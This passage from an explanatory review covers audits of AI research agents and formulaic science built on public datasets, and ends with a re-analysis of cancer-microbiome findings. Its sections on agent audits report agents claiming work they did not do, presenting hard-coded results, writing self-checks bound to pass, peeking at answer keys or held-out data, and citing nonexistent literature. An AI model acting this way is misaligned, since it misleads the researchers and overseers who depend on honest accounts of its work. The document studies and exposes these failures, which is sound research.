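Luo and colleagues did not measure how much such selection inflates a published result. The inflation depends heavily on the size of the test set. Suppose a system tries five models, each with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, and reports the best result. On average, the reported accuracy will be about half a percentage point too high with 10,000 test records, as in this audit, and nearly five points too high with 100.

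### Auditing with the logs and without them

To find out whether an outsider could catch these faults, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 research projects for each fault, half of them faulty. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project both from the paper alone and from the paper with the execution logs and code.

| Fault | Caught from the paper | False alarms from the paper | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
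|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Overall, the auditor was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, no better than chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The auditor improved most at detecting leakage, because the code shows how the system divided its data.

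If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the projects flagged by the better-informed auditor would have it, and the rest would be false alarms. The test may also overstate the auditor's accuracy, because the researchers planted faults by hand where too few occurred naturally, as with leakage, and the auditor's instructions named the fault to look for.

### Into the Unknown

The language models in that audit are now old. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine much newer agents on fifteen open research problems. Ten current or former US national laboratory scientists proposed the problems, which are unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. For each problem, the agents received the original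 paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, and they had no time limit.

The agents wrote 135 papers. An AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, read each one alongside its code and logs and applied three gates:

- The integrity gate asks whether the paper is free of fabrication and of claims that the records do not support. Twenty-one papers passed.
- The completeness gate asks whether the agent supplied everything the task required. One paper passed, and it had also passed the integrity gate.
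- The sufficiency gate asks whether the work meets the scientist's own standard. No paper passed.

GPT-6-Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity gate, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote six, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The other six agents wrote none of them.

A paper fails one of these gates if it misses a single condition. If 90% of the conditions were enough, 31 papers would pass the integrity gate, all from the same three agents. The completeness gate is partly a test of record-keeping, and 128 papers lacked required files such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation. An integrity failure doesn't mean that a paper's main finding is false. One paper, for example, reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320.

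The most common integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). In 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data during development. Only two papers presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them.

Some false claims began with a check that was bound to pass. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had run, but took the list of expected experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. The second program reported 41 out of 41 experiments complete, although four planned ones had never started. Lee and colleagues inspected the full record of 64 attempts and found this kind of lenient self-checking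 in 58.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined individual numbers from 18 of these submissions. After they excluded values that were only settings, 211 reported results remained. They traced 158 to the right place in the agent's files. Another 47 appeared in the files only as results for something else, and six did not appear as results at all.

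They call the second kind of error misattribution. One paper gives 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the agent's files record 0.0453 as a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another paper credits its new method with a score of 0.9992 that the files record for the baseline, the existing method it was compared with. A number missing from the files isn't proof of fabrication, since the agent may have calculated it without saving it or copied it from earlier literature.

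Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that an unsupported number is usually a real one in the wrong place, since 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) matched something in the agents' files. One of their own checks weakens that conclusion. They altered the last digits of reported numbers to make values that were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered values also matched something, because an agent's files contain so many numbers. An invented number would therefore usually match too. For the 0.9992, the files point to a specific mix-up between two related runs, which is much better evidence of carelessness. In a few other cases the only match was an unrelated line, such as a timer reading of 1.57 seconds for a reported ratio of 1.57.

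They also had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge, GPT-6-Astra, had passed six, so the total of 21 depends partly on the judge. Both models rated the OpenAI agents' papers cleanest, which weakens the suspicion that GPT-6-Astra favoured the papers it had written itself.

### Reviewers that ran the code

Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said that Luo and colleagues' main finding deserved serious attention, according to the Chinese version of the *Science* story, *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (Jones, 2026). He then co-led a much larger trial with Rehaan Ahmad. They and their colleagues describe it in a November 2026 preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, and Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

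For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and paid for the computing, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so other agents could rerun them. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

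Maier reports that agents reproduced every claim they tested when they recomputed headline findings from the saved files. That is a far better record than in *Into the Unknown*. The ledger may explain part of the difference, and so may the choice of what to check, because the agents did not recompute every number in a paper.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. Across the whole trial, only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, which removed one reason to p-hack. But 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results made the opposite mistake, treating the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Agents also mistook data artifacts for findings. In one case, they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded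 service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

Reviewing worked well only when the reviewer could examine or run the code. In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts (69%), but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%) because those versions disclosed the limitation. With rates this close, the objections gave an editor almost no help in telling bad papers from good ones.

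When the referees stopped during a credit outage, the AI editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found a mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One program checked its answers by looking them up in the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct result. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

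A guest editor later wrote programs to test 276 of the referees' criticisms and ran them on the deposited data. Criticisms the referees had rated major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and those rated minor did so in 24 of 120 (20%), so the severity ratings were somewhat informative.

The trial's best-known claim, reported in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), is that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. Two Gemini models made this comparison by reading the full text of 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints, without running any code. Elsewhere in the trial, all 21 text-only AI judging set-ups failed a simple check that used scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers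 from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

### Grading Kosmos statement by statement

Kosmos, a system built by the company Edison Scientific, is closer to data mining in the ordinary sense. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it carries out 166 data-analysis tasks and reads 1,500 papers, then condenses what it has found into three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing Kosmos's own code or citations. A statement counted as accurate if the scientist could reproduce it with a new analysis or find support for it in the literature. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

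| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

An average report contained about seven wrong statements out of 34. Interpretations, where a discovery would usually be stated, were the least accurate. But the sample included only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%.

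The 85.5% of data analysis statements graded as accurate can include false discoveries, because a scientist who analyses the same dataset again will also reproduce a chance pattern or a data artifact and mark the statement as accurate. The grading also does not account for how results were selected for the reports. If each of the 166 analyses tested one effect that did not exist, about eight would be significant at the 0.05 level, and a reader of the reports could not tell how many others had found nothing.

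In one of its successes, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice and matched the human researchers' effect sizes almost exactly. It then argued that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the measurements showed how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast it was being made.

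An outside test also had mixed results. *When AI Does Science* (2025) checked three hypotheses from Kosmos in radiation biology. One, which involved a gene called CDO1, remained significant under statistical testing. Another failed. The third had some power to predict how patients fared, but so did other signals in the same data, so Kosmos had not found anything specific. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, but unlike the statement grading, this test checked whether Kosmos's chosen pattern stood out from the alternatives.

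### One pattern, several theories

Language models can also supply an interpretation for almost any result. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, demonstrated this on a large scale by searching company accounts for quantities that predict stock returns. LeCompte, who writes for an investment research site, sets out the steps:

1. They built 31,460 candidate predictors from accounting variables.
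2. They removed duplicates and those with unsuitable data, which left 17,074.
3. They tested whether each predicted returns after adjusting for factors already known to do so, which left 183.
4. They applied a further set of checks, which left 96.

A language model then wrote three complete papers about each surviving predictor, 288 in all. Every paper gave its predictor an inventive name, a theory of why it should work, and citations to support the theory, some to literature that does not exist. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), has 95 predictors, and a summary on Velikov's website describes four papers for each. One attributes the pattern to news spreading slowly among investors, one to how firms produce, and one to how households consume. In the fourth, the model could choose any explanation.

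The statistics behind these papers were reasonably careful. Only 96 patterns, 0.3% of the original candidates, passed the tests, far below the 5% that chance alone would get past a single test at the 0.05 level. Some of the 96 may well be real. But the theories add no evidence for them, because the model wrote each theory after the search had found the pattern and would have written one just as easily for any other pattern.

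Novy-Marx and Velikov say that AI can be abused in this way to "industrialize HARKing". Velikov told Penn State that academics already HARKed, but that AI changes the scale. Someone who saw all the papers on one predictor would notice that they explain the same result in incompatible ways, but a journal editor who received just one would see an ordinary paper whose test confirmed its hypothesis.

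### Which faults an audit can find

Fabrication is the easiest of these faults to establish if the auditor has the code and can run it. The auditor can see in the code where an answer was typed in or an invented dataset was used in place of the real one. Checking only that the paper's numbers match the output files would miss invented data, because numbers calculated from it also match.

Catching careless reporting requires comparing each claim with the result it describes, and auditors often miss errors when the records are untidy. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers deliberately altered claims in the output of three systems, including Kosmos, and had AI auditors look for the altered claims. One gave the rate at which a model confused two rare classes as 34% instead of 43%. Four of the nine auditors missed the change because the correct figure was buried in the output of a notebook and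 did not appear in the main results table.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) reports that its system's papers passed all four of its integrity audits. The scores could be reproduced, the methods matched the code, the solutions broke no rules of the task, and all 1,814 references existed. The developers audited their own system, so an independent repeat would be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that the failures in *Into the Unknown* can be avoided.

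Selection is harder to find because every reported number can be correct. Luo and colleagues' auditor caught it less often than any other fault, with or without the logs. The judge in *Into the Unknown* recorded selective reporting on only 5% of the relevant criteria, which may mean that it was rare or that the judge could not detect it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned it. The transcripts clearly showed this, and most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow.

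An execution log normally covers a single run. If someone runs a system ten times and submits the paper they like best, the paper's numbers will match its files and its code will match its text, but the log won't show the other nine runs.

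## Counts of formulaic papers drawn from public health datasets

An auditor can check an AI-written paper against its code only when the code is available and the paper's origin is known. Neither is true of most published papers, so some researchers have looked for mass production by counting papers that follow the same template.

The main example is NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. Every two years it recruits about 10,000 new people, interviews them, examines them and runs laboratory tests. The latest round covers more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data without registering, and free software packages find, extract and analyse them.

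A formulaic paper needs one predictor, one disease and a standard regression that adjusts for factors such as age, sex and smoking. To write the next paper, the author changes the predictor or the disease, or swaps the two. One NHANES paper uses C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, as a predictor of gum disease, and another tries to predict C-reactive protein from health behaviour. The dataset offers many possible topics. Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai (2026), in *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk*, paired exposures such as nutrients and pollutants with body measurements such as cholesterol, and found 123,774 pairs with enough NHANES data to test.

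### From four papers a year to 190

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues counted formulaic papers for *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*. They searched two databases for titles that contained "NHANES", a word such as "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and kept only papers that proposed a link between a single predictor and a health condition.

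After exclusions, 341 papers in 147 journals remained. The count averaged about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Two of the 25 papers published up to 2020 had a primary affiliation in China, compared with 292 of the 316 published from 2021 onwards.

A title search misses any paper with a less predictable title. It can also exaggerate growth if titles change. In a broader sample of NHANES papers, the share that named the survey in the title doubled between 2022 and 2025, from 21.5% to 43.4%. That could explain a doubling in the count, but not a rise from 33 to 190.

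### Choosing the years

NHANES recruits new people in every round, so an analyst can combine all the rounds that include the necessary variables. Suchak and colleagues checked 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score calculated from blood-cell counts, and found that only four used all the available years. Two papers linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed for 1999 to 2020.

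The ten rounds from 1999 to 2018 alone allow 55 runs of consecutive rounds. An author who can also restrict the analysis to men, women or one age group can choose from hundreds of versions of the same test. Many of the 341 papers did report on particular age groups or on one sex. Miao and colleagues' agents reached opposing conclusions about coffee and health from NHANES, which shows how much such choices can change a result.

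Some of the omissions look harmless. For example, two of the 14 papers left out only the final two years. The stronger complaint is that authors seldom explained their choice of years, so a reader can't tell whether they had a practical reason or were searching for a significant result.

### Re-testing the depression papers

Depression was the condition most often studied, with 28 papers. Each reported a statistically significant association, and none corrected for the number of predictors that others had tried on the same data. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one family of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and controls the FDR however the tests are correlated. Thirteen of the 28 associations remained statistically significant.

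The stricter version takes each Benjamini–Hochberg limit and divides it by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 28 tests that sum is 3.93, so the limit at rank k is

k × 0.05 / (28 × 3.93) = k × 0.00045

Four of the 28 results show what happens.

| Rank | Predictor of depression | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.0059 |
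| 15 | Muscle mass | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.0068 |
| 23 | Vitamin D in the blood | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.0105 |
| 28 | Blood pressure | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.0127 |

Every result after the thirteenth fails under the stricter limits, though all 28 would have survived under the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg limits. All the results on a list of published findings are bound to survive the ordinary limits, because the last limit is 0.05 and every p-value on the list is already below 0.05. The procedure also needs the non-significant tests, which are missing from the list.

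So the figure of 13 depends on the choice of correction, and Suchak and colleagues accept that nobody can determine the true number of hypotheses. Still, the division between strong and weak results is less arbitrary than this suggests. If researchers had tried 400 predictors of depression and the 372 unpublished ones were all non-significant, the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg correction would pass 12 of the 28 published ones, which are all of the original 13 except inflammatory bowel disease.

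The p-values also look suspicious. Thirteen of the 28 (46%) lie between 0.02 and 0.05. If there is no effect, 60% of significant results should fall in that range, compared with about 15% if the effect is real and the study has 80% power. The observed share is consistent with a mixture of real and chance associations, but many weak, real associations could also produce it.

An association that survives the correction is less likely to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the predictor causes depression. People with depression may eat differently, exercise less or have less money, and any of these can link depression to dozens of blood measurements.

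### Nine datasets above their trend

NHANES was one case among several. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned any of 36 health and biomedical datasets. They excluded five datasets with too few papers or too short a history. For each of the other 31, they fitted a standard forecasting model to the yearly counts from 2014 to 2022 and projected it forward. They called growth abnormal if the 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% interval.

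Nine datasets met that definition.

| Dataset | What it holds | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 | Country with the largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US public health statistics, including deaths | 17.4 | Pakistan |
| TriNetX | Patient records from hospitals | 8.0 | United States |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects | 5.6 | China |
| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | 5.5 | China |
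| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death worldwide | 3.2 | China |
| CHARLS | A survey of older people in China | 2.9 | China |
| NHANES | The US health and nutrition survey | 2.4 | China |
| UK Biobank | Genetic and health data on British volunteers | 2.3 | China |
| MIMIC | Intensive-care records | 2.3 | China |

Together these datasets appeared in 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. For the typical dataset among the 36, the number of papers grew by a factor of only 1.2. The number of papers mentioning "genomics", which Spick and colleagues used as a comparison, grew by a factor of 1.4.

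A forecast from nine yearly counts is rough, and a dataset can exceed its upper limit by chance. With 31 datasets and a 95% interval, slightly less than one should do so. Nine datasets did, and increases of 5 or 17 times are clear without a precise test. The smaller increases are more open to doubt. UK Biobank, for instance, has released new data over the period, which would attract legitimate research.

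Titles also became more alike. The share of papers on CDC WONDER with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% by 2025. In genomics, the share of titles containing any given word changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

In *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues examined papers that use CDC WONDER. The number of these papers rose from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025, and their average number of authors rose from two to eight. The 40 papers in a random sample had completely different author lists, but all used the same software to find the years in which a trend changed direction, divided the population in the same way, and included practically the same paragraph on limitations.

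These papers carry different risks from the NHANES ones. A rise in recorded deaths from heart disease is usually a real feature of the records, so a paper that reports it is more likely to be pointless than false. Papers that use FAERS are more dangerous because its reports are voluntary, so publicity about a drug can increase the number of reports without any change in what the drug does. An association in FAERS may therefore be a data artifact, and Spick and colleagues warn that such papers could frighten patients or falsely reassure them.

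### The same finding, published six times

Some authors reuse both the exposure and the outcome from an earlier paper. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, searched NHANES papers for pairs of exposure and outcome that appeared more than once. They ignored small differences, such as the years covered or the exact age range, but treated a study of cancer survivors, for example, as a separate topic.

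They found 411 redundant papers on 156 pairs. Three pairs had six papers each, including the pair linking chronic kidney disease to a score for diet and lifestyle. The number of redundant papers rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled.

Duplication should increase as a dataset becomes more popular. If the number of papers per year doubles and authors pick topics independently, accidental matches within a year roughly quadruple. But this doesn't explain most of the increase. Authors may have chosen the same fashionable predictors, or one organization may have sold the same study to several customers.

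Six papers on the same pair of variables are mostly analyses of the same people, so they are not six independent confirmations. If the association is a fluke in the survey, every paper will repeat it. A meta-analysis that counted the papers as independent would overstate the evidence more with each one it included.

One example is whether vitamin D is associated with depression, the question on which Fa and Culjak's two agents reached opposite answers. One careful NHANES study found that the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people could reliably afford food. Three simpler papers reported that the association was real. When Maupin and colleagues checked, those three papers had 30 citations between them and the careful study had two.

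### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Most of the growth came after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Language models can write the analysis code and the text, and they can also disguise copying. Maupin and colleagues used them to rewrite three sets of published NHANES papers as new manuscripts, which took about two hours each. A leading plagiarism checker attributed no more than 5% of any manuscript to a single source, which is below the level that usually prompts concern. The experiment shows that AI makes this kind of copying easy, but not that the 411 papers were produced this way. None of the counting studies measured AI use in the papers they counted.

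The first jump in Suchak and colleagues' count, from about four papers a year to 33, came in 2022, so almost all of those papers must predate ChatGPT. The timing also varied between datasets. Paper counts for NHANES, FinnGen and the Global Burden of Disease rose above their trends in 2023, and those for FAERS did so in 2024, while counts for CDC WONDER and TriNetX grew most sharply in 2025. Counts for 22 of the 31 datasets stayed within their forecasts, and papers on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large and much-used collection, fell by a fifth. Researchers in all these fields had the same language models, so AI alone can't explain why papers increased sharply for some datasets and not others.

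Easier software explains part of the difference. TriNetX users choose groups of patients on a dashboard and receive finished statistics, usually without seeing individual records. By August 2026 the platform had featured in more than 4,400 articles, according to Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* (2026), a guest post by three researchers, one of whom had used it. They add that the records behind the dashboard keep changing, so even the original authors often can't reproduce a result. Science's *Medical students are using a popular research tool* describes critics' worries that the platform lets inexperienced researchers produce unreliable studies, and mentions AI only as a possible aid.

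Hospital doctors in China and junior doctors competing for training posts in the United States benefit from having more publications. Some buy authorship from paper mills, which are businesses that produce manuscripts for sale. Others write the papers themselves, sometimes after a course that teaches the template. Spick and colleagues say they cannot tell from the outside whether papers come from a paper mill or from many individuals using language models. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, think that both contribute, with ready-made pipelines supplying the analysis and language models supplying the text.

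Most plausibly, AI sped up a practice that incentives and convenient data had already started. How much it added is unknown. Finding out would require establishing how a sample of these papers was written, and their authors have little reason to disclose this.

### How many of the papers are false?

A formulaic paper may be correct. Suchak and colleagues say that they are not criticizing individual papers and that some of the associations may be of scientific interest.

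The atlas by Patel and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how many formulaic papers would report chance results. Of its 123,774 pairs, 5,674 passed a Bonferroni correction and 15,386 passed the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction at 5%. If none of the other 108,000 or so pairs were really associated, about 5,400 would still have a p-value below 0.05. Someone who published a paper on every pair below that threshold would have nearly 21,000 papers, and slightly more than a quarter would report a chance result. Authors who also choose their years and age groups would have a higher share of chance results. However, some pairs that failed the correction are probably real but weak associations, which would lower the share.

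The remaining three-quarters would not all be useful. Among the pairs that passed the Bonferroni correction, the exposure typically explained 0.6% of the variation in the measurement. More than 900 significant associations changed direction once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, education and ethnicity. For example, higher blood cadmium was associated with higher weight for height before the adjustment and lower weight for height after it. An author could have published either result with a very small p-value.

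### What the publishers did

Frontiers, which published 29% of the redundant papers that Maupin and colleagues found, acted first, in July 2024, by requiring independent validation for studies that apply Mendelian randomization to public health data. This method, which uses inherited genetic variants to judge whether an exposure causes a disease, had also become a template for formulaic papers. In 2025 Frontiers extended the rule to all papers based on simple queries of public datasets, including NHANES. Authors must now add a new experiment or data from their own institution.

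The non-profit publisher PLOS followed in September 2025 with shared standards on the research question and the age of the dataset. In its announcement, PLOS said that rigorous studies of this kind are valuable for measuring how common a disease is and for generating hypotheses, but that it was particularly concerned about data dredging and splitting one study into several papers.

Judging by the available figures, the rules keep papers out of these publishers' journals. *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), a statement by Frontiers, reports that Mendelian randomization submissions fell by 61% in the first month and by more than 70% by September 2025. By then, Frontiers had rejected 5,513 of those studies, along with 1,382 NHANES papers since May 2025. At *PLOS One*, the rejection rate for papers on open health data rose from 40% to 94%, according to its editor-in-chief.

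It is unclear whether fewer such papers are now published overall. Maupin and colleagues suspect that the rules diverted submissions to other journals. They also suggest in their CDC WONDER study that paper mills may have moved to that dataset because NHANES papers had become harder to publish, but the evidence for such a move is thin. Most NHANES papers came from China, while the surge in CDC WONDER papers involved authors in Pakistan, India and the United States, so the same people do not appear to have switched datasets. Spick and colleagues also saw no obvious sign that authors abandon one dataset when they discover another. Nobody has compared the share of false findings before and after the rules.

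### The case for exploring open data

Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, doubt that a 94% rejection rate is healthy. They argue that frequent reuse is a sign that a dataset is good, and that strict rules may shut out early, exploratory work. They also warn editors against treating a lack of rigour as proof of bad intent. Frontiers' demand for data from the author's own institution is especially hard on someone who has a good question but no laboratory or patients.

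As an alternative, they point to Japanese surveys that invite outside researchers to collaborate but don't release the data to everyone. They also suggest that journals could require authors to post a preprint when they submit a paper, so that their names stay attached to weak work even if the journal rejects it. They concede that this might not deter many people. In October 2025 the operators of OSF Preprints announced that they would suspend their general server indefinitely, partly because of the volume of AI-generated and paper-mill material.

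Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) argue in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* that free access needs safeguards. Spick and colleagues also recommend controlled access, together with preregistration. But an application form is a weak barrier by itself. CHARLS requires one and MIMIC requires credentials, yet the number of papers using each still more than doubled in three years.

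The atlas is also exploratory work on open data, and its search was much larger than that of any template paper. Its researchers tested every pair they could, corrected for all the tests and published all the results, including associations that failed correction. Of the pairs that passed Bonferroni, 41% were significant at 0.05 in more than one survey round, compared with 0.8% of those that failed both corrections.

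Spick and colleagues suggest, more radically, that journals should treat any simple association in an open dataset as if it were already online and therefore not worth a paper. Anyone can now look up the associations between many NHANES measurements, such as cholesterol and lung function, in the atlas's online database.

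## Re-analyses of two headline findings: cancer microbes and robot-made materials

Critics went back to the data behind two widely reported discoveries to check whether they were false. One was about microbes in tumours, and the other was about new materials made in a robotic laboratory. Both cases are well known because something went wrong, so they show how errors arise but not how common they are.

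### A microbial signature for nearly every cancer

Microbes cause a few cancers. Some types of human papillomavirus (HPV) cause cervical cancer, for instance, and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* can cause stomach cancer. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) examined 33 types of cancer and reported a distinctive mixture of microbes in 32 of them. Most of their machine-learning models recognized a cancer type from its microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. Some of the models worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer.

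The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from patients' tumours, blood and healthy tissue. Its purpose was to study human genes, but sequencing a tumour also picks up DNA from any microbes in it. Poore and colleagues looked for that DNA in several steps:

1. A sequencing machine had read the DNA in each sample as millions of short fragments, called reads. The Atlas had already matched most of these to the human genome, and the researchers took the reads that did not match.
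2. A program called Kraken compared each leftover read with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes. It assigned a read to a microbe if the two shared an exact stretch of at least 31 DNA letters.
3. The researchers counted the reads for each of 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in each of 17,625 samples.
4. They removed suspected contaminants and normalized the counts, which means adjusting them to remove differences caused by where and how laboratories had sequenced the samples.
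5. For each cancer type, they trained a model to tell its normalized counts from those of all the other types.

Some of the microbes these models relied on made no sense. In one set of models, the most important microbe for identifying adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, was *Hepandensovirus*. In Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the computational biologist Steven Salzberg pointed out that this is a shrimp virus. Other models used species known only from plants, the ocean or extreme environments.

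Salzberg was a senior member of the team that wrote *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023). The team saw the odd species as a reason to look closely at the models, but not as a fatal flaw in themselves. They knew the tools well, since one of their laboratories had developed Kraken. They found two errors and argued that either one would invalidate the study.

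### Human DNA counted as bacterial

The first error arose because many of the leftover reads were human. They had been missed because matching reads to a reference genome is imperfect and the reference genomes of the time were incomplete. When Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from three cancer types with a complete human genome published in 2022, they found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million more human reads per sample.

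Kraken then looked for these human reads in a database of microbes. Thousands of bacterial genomes in public databases are unfinished drafts that contain scraps of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Kraken labels a human read as bacterial if it matches one of these scraps. The database also left out the human genome, so Kraken could not find the correct match.

Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that the most common human contaminants in bacterial genomes are sequences that occur many times in the human genome. Any human sample contains large numbers of reads from these repeats, and all of them can match a bacterial genome that contains a single copy, producing a very large false count for that bacterium.

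For bladder cancer, these are the average counts per sample for the three genera that the 2020 study found most abundant:

| Genus | Reads in the 2020 study | Reads in the re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

Among all the bladder cancer counts of ten reads or more, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

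Gihawi and colleagues confirmed the cause by re-analysing reads from one bladder tumour. The 2020 study had reported 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads in this tumour, but Gihawi's team had found only one. They matched the tumour's leftover reads to a database that held only *Streptococcus* genomes, including draft genomes, and got 1.4 million matches, 98% of which also matched the human genome. When they added only the human genome to the database, the number of *Streptococcus* matches fell to about 10,800.

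### Signatures made from zeros

The second error came from the normalization. In the raw data, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no *Hepandensovirus* reads and the other had two, so a model could not have learned to recognize adrenocortical tumours from those counts. After normalization, however, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A model that flagged every sample at or below that value would identify 90% of the adrenocortical tumours and wrongly flag 0.4% of the other samples.

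An invented example shows how data processing can turn zero counts into values that reveal the cancer type. Suppose that sequencing finds no reads from a certain virus in six tumours, three of cancer type A and three of type B. Analysts often take logarithms of counts, and zero has no logarithm, so their software first adds half a read to every count. It then divides by the total number of reads in the sample, since a sample with more reads will have more from every microbe.

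| Tumour | Cancer type | Reads from the virus | Total reads (millions) | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5/1.0 = 0.500 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5/1.1 = 0.455 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 3.8 | 0.5/3.8 = 0.132 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 4.0 | 0.5/4.0 = 0.125 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 4.2 | 0.5/4.2 = 0.119 |

A model that assigns every tumour above 0.3 to type A classifies all six correctly, although none of them contains the virus. It can separate the two types because laboratories sequenced the type B tumours more deeply. It would also correctly classify held-out tumours from the same laboratories.

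Real normalization software is more complicated, and Gihawi and colleagues could not determine which step went wrong. They suspected that information about cancer type had leaked into the data during the adjustment.

They could show, though, how well models performed with only the tags to learn from. They picked out 16,567 samples and 170 genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing a model could learn from. They then replaced the zeros with the normalized values available for 66 of those genera, kept only the primary tumours, and ran the 2020 study's code. The typical model caught 94% of the tumours of its cancer type and correctly excluded 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 performed as well as the originals or better. The original models' accuracy was therefore no evidence of microbes, because models could be about as accurate without any, though this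 doesn't prove that the originals used only the tags.

### The defence and the retraction

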